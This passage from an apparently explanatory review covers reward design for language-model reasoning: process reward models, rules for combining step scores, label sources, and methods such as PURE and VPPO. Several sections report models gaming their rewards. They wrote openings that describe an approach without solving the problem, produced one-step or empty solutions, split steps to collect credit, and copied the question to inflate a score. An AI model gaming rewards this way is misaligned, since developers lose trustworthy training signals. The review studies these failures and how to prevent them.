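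The decline doesn't occur on every task. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% with the same kind of reward, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 tasks, both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Answer-only rewards may therefore do less harm on problems that a model can't solve without working them out. The models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, so the results may not apply to much longer chains.

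Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One is to train the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, using reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

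The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

r = r_answer + α · SR or r = r_answer + β · CIR

With α or β set to 1, adding either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could improve its SR score just by copying the question into its reasoning, since GPT-4o mini would then have the question either way. A stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question suggests that most of the improvement is real.

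Rewarding CIR has a different weakness, because it could discourage checking and encourage models to leave their conclusions until last. If a model reaches its answer halfway through and uses the second half to check it, the probability barely changes during the checking, so CIR is only about half of what it would be if the answer had emerged at the end.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step of the working, but this doesn't remove last-token pooling. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, train theirs at the last token of every step, so a ten-step solution gets ten last-token scores.

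The meaning of a score depends on the training labels. People or a judge model can mark whether each step is correct. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model instead continues the solution several times from a given step, and developers count how often it reaches the right answer. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but like the outputs of TCRM, the resulting label predicts whether the final answer will be right. It doesn't grade the step itself, because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

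Even the correctness of a step is hard to define after a mistake, because later steps may follow logically from something false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole solution up to each step. Once one of these partial solutions contains an error, every longer one does too. If the scores were perfect, the last would always be the lowest, so reading only that one would be enough.

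In practice, step scores often rise again after a bad step, so developers need a rule for combining them into one score. For example, solution A might score 0.90, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.97 on its five steps, while solution B scores 0.80 on all five.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.80 | A |
| Mean | 0.804 | 0.800 | A, barely |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
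| Product | 0.22 | 0.33 | B |

If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, A probably has a mistake in its third step, and B is the better choice. If they are forecasts of whether the final answer will be correct, A looked likely to fail after three steps but now has a 97% chance of being right, so A is better. Multiplying the scores also penalises longer responses. Ten steps at 0.80 would give 0.11, even though none of those steps is worse than B's steps.

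Zhang and colleagues reason similarly. They recommend the last score for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for models trained on labels from people or judges. The next table shows the average accuracy (in percent, over seven benchmarks) of each rule when process reward models chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Process reward model | Labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
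|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRM800K data | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

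The last score did worst for the bottom two models, as the argument implies. But it did best for only one of the four models with pure Monte Carlo labels, or three of the four if one benchmark, MMLU STEM, is left out. Most of the differences are about a point. Taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all but two entries in the table.

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the minimum, last and mean step scores on questions from 14 subjects, including law, biology and history. The minimum gave the largest improvement overall. This fits the recommendation, because they trained VersaPRM on labels from a judge model that looked for the first bad step.

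They also used the combined scores as votes. Each answer gets the sum of the scores of all solutions that reach it, and the answer with the highest total wins. With scores combined by taking the minimum, this voting raised accuracy from 57.2% with ordinary majority voting to 61.2%, and from 35.9% to 43.9% in law. The combining rule explains only part of this improvement, since process reward models trained only on maths gained at most about one point with the same rule.

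### Process reward models that mostly judge the answer

A process reward model that worked as intended would usually give its lowest score in a flawed solution to a wrong step, wherever that step was. Zhang and colleagues found that four open models (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B) gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. In those solutions, the minimum rule gives the same result as reading only the score of the final step, which usually contains the answer.

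Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. They attribute it to the habit of tuning process reward models for best-of-N, which measures only whether the selected answer is right. But they compared finished models and didn't track any model during tuning. Monte Carlo labels could also produce this pattern without that tuning. A model trained on them learns to forecast whether the final answer will be right, so it should give a wrong solution its lowest score at the end, when no chance of a right answer remains.

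A better test uses solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, like the one for 16/64. ProcessBench contains 521 of these. Seven open models from other developers located the wrong step in only 10% to 28% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located 3.8% of the wrong steps, and the one trained on PRM800K's human labels located 38.2%. The datasets also differ in size and in the solutions they contain, but pooling can't explain the gap, because both models read the last token of each step. This is some of the clearest evidence that training data can make a model's scores depend only on the answer.

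Best-of-N tests don't reveal the problem. The next table compares three models trained on different labels. The last column gives each model's ProcessBench F1 score, out of 100, for finding the first error or recognising that there isn't one.

| Labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
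| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tests, so a developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would choose the one that is worst at finding errors, though the best-of-8 scores are only a point apart. A model that checks steps well may reject a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed working. Best-of-N counts this as a mistake if the solution the model picks instead has a wrong answer.

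To improve the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a judge model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. They trained their final models on data filtered this way. When a solution reached the right answer despite a wrong step, the seven-billion-parameter model located that step in 53.9% of cases and the 72-billion-parameter model in 58.1%. Both models also gave their lowest score to the final step much less often.

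### Training on step scores

Process reward models have been more useful for choosing solutions than for training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selection and search if the step scores are reliable. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because the models being trained learn to exploit noisy step scores.

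Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this exploitation to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Each step normally gets the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so a model can increase its total by adding steps that score well. One example from their training is a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps describe what to do, and the other six do it, with the first mistake in step 5. The table shows each step's credit under the usual sum and under their alternative, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

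| Step | Sum | Minimum-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training with the sum makes the first three steps much more likely and the rest less likely. The model can therefore learn to describe an approach without ever solving the problem, one of the failures that Cheng and colleagues observed.

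Their method, PURE, bases credit on the worst step, w. If r_t is the reward for step t of n, the credit is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

In practice they use a softer version. They multiply each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards, and then add up the results as usual:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/τ)

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the exact minimum. The table uses τ = 1. Every step loses credit because the solution is wrong, and the step with the first mistake loses the most.

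Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum matched the results of answer checking in about 30% as many training steps. Adding a 10% share of checked answers to the step scores produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks. Some models still learned to cheat by writing a solution with one step or none.

Minimum-based credit also penalises good steps. Step 4 in the example scores 0.90 but loses almost as much credit as the mistake that follows it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, try to avoid this with a method called VPPO. They use a process reward model only to find the first error, which they take to be the first step that scores below 0.8. A solution with the right answer gets a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the part before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0.

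For example, suppose one of four attempts at a problem is right, and the other three are each sound for the first 40% of their length. The wrong attempts average 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the average over all four is 0.4. Subtracting this average gives the right solution a credit of +0.6, the sound openings +0.1, and the text after each first error −0.4. If the reward depended only on the answer, the average would be 0.25, and every token in the wrong attempts would get −0.25.

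When most attempts succeed, the average rises above 0.5 and even sound openings get negative credit. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend raising this negative credit to zero for stronger models.

In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct openings made up 34% of the steps on average. On eight of 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition, the model failed in all 32 attempts but found the right answer when it continued from one of its own correct openings. However, it had 32 new tries from each opening, and extra tries from the beginning might also have solved some of these problems.

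The first version of VPPO let a model get more of its text rewarded by splitting a large step that contained an error into many small steps, most of them correct. To discourage this, Liu, Yu and colleagues withhold the reward from the end of each correct opening, usually for as many tokens as the prompt contains. This change greatly reduced the number of steps.

The following table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight maths benchmarks. The middle method adds the mean step score to the reward for the answer.

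| Model | Answer only | Answer and mean step score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Adding the mean step score made all three models worse than rewarding the answer alone. VPPO, which uses step scores from the same kind of model, improved them by 1.4 to 1.9 points. The location of the first error therefore seems more useful for training than the scores themselves. But VPPO checks for errors only when the answer is wrong, so it would still give full credit to the solution that crosses out the 6s.

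Step rewards can change the form of the reasoning as well as its accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on maths with different mixtures of step and answer rewards. Rewarding only the steps raised the share of right answers from 33% to 64%, but these solutions differed most from the reference solutions in their number of steps. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward scored highest for logical validity, at 0.60.

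### Scoring the reasoning separately from the reply

Many recent models write a long reasoning trace and then a short reply for the user. If a reward model reads both and takes its score from the last token, that token comes at the end of the reply, possibly thousands of tokens after an early mistake in the trace. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that outcome rewards depend mainly on the reply, and adds a reward for the trace. This reward scores the trace as a whole, because in open-ended tasks the value of a single step often depends on what the user wanted and on trade-offs between aims.

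*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a Thinking Reward Model that reads only the trace, not the reply, and returns one number. It is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, except that both traces in every training pair lead to the right answer. A reward head learns only from differences within pairs, so it can't learn from these pairs to prefer right answers to wrong ones and has to learn from the reasoning.

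To decide which trace in each pair was better, Zhang, Li and colleagues used a language model to turn each trace into a graph showing which steps build on which. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then compared the two traces' overall structure and the steps on the main path to the answer, judging both efficiency and soundness. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the traces, which left 103,000 training pairs.

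Choosing solutions by the quality of their traces improved results by up to 19.3%, and adding the trace score to the reward in reinforcement learning improved them by up to 3.9%. Good reasoning therefore seems to help identify right answers, even though the reward model never learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test whether an early mistake in a trace lowers the score as much as a late one. The model reduces a very long text to one number, so it could be sensitive to the end of the trace.

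*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) avoids a separate judge. It trains models to answer queries about images, and it rewards a trace according to how probable the correct answer becomes after it:

R_think = average over the answer's tokens of π(token | image, query, trace, earlier answer tokens)

where π is the model in training. The method uses the correct answer here instead of the model's own, because a confident but wrong trace makes the model's own answer highly probable too. A further term links the quality of the trace to the quality of the answer that the model actually gives.

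This needs no labels for individual steps, but it needs a known answer. It may also be easy to satisfy with a good ending. A trace that contains several mistakes but states the right answer in its last line could make that answer almost certain, and would score about as well as a trace sound throughout.
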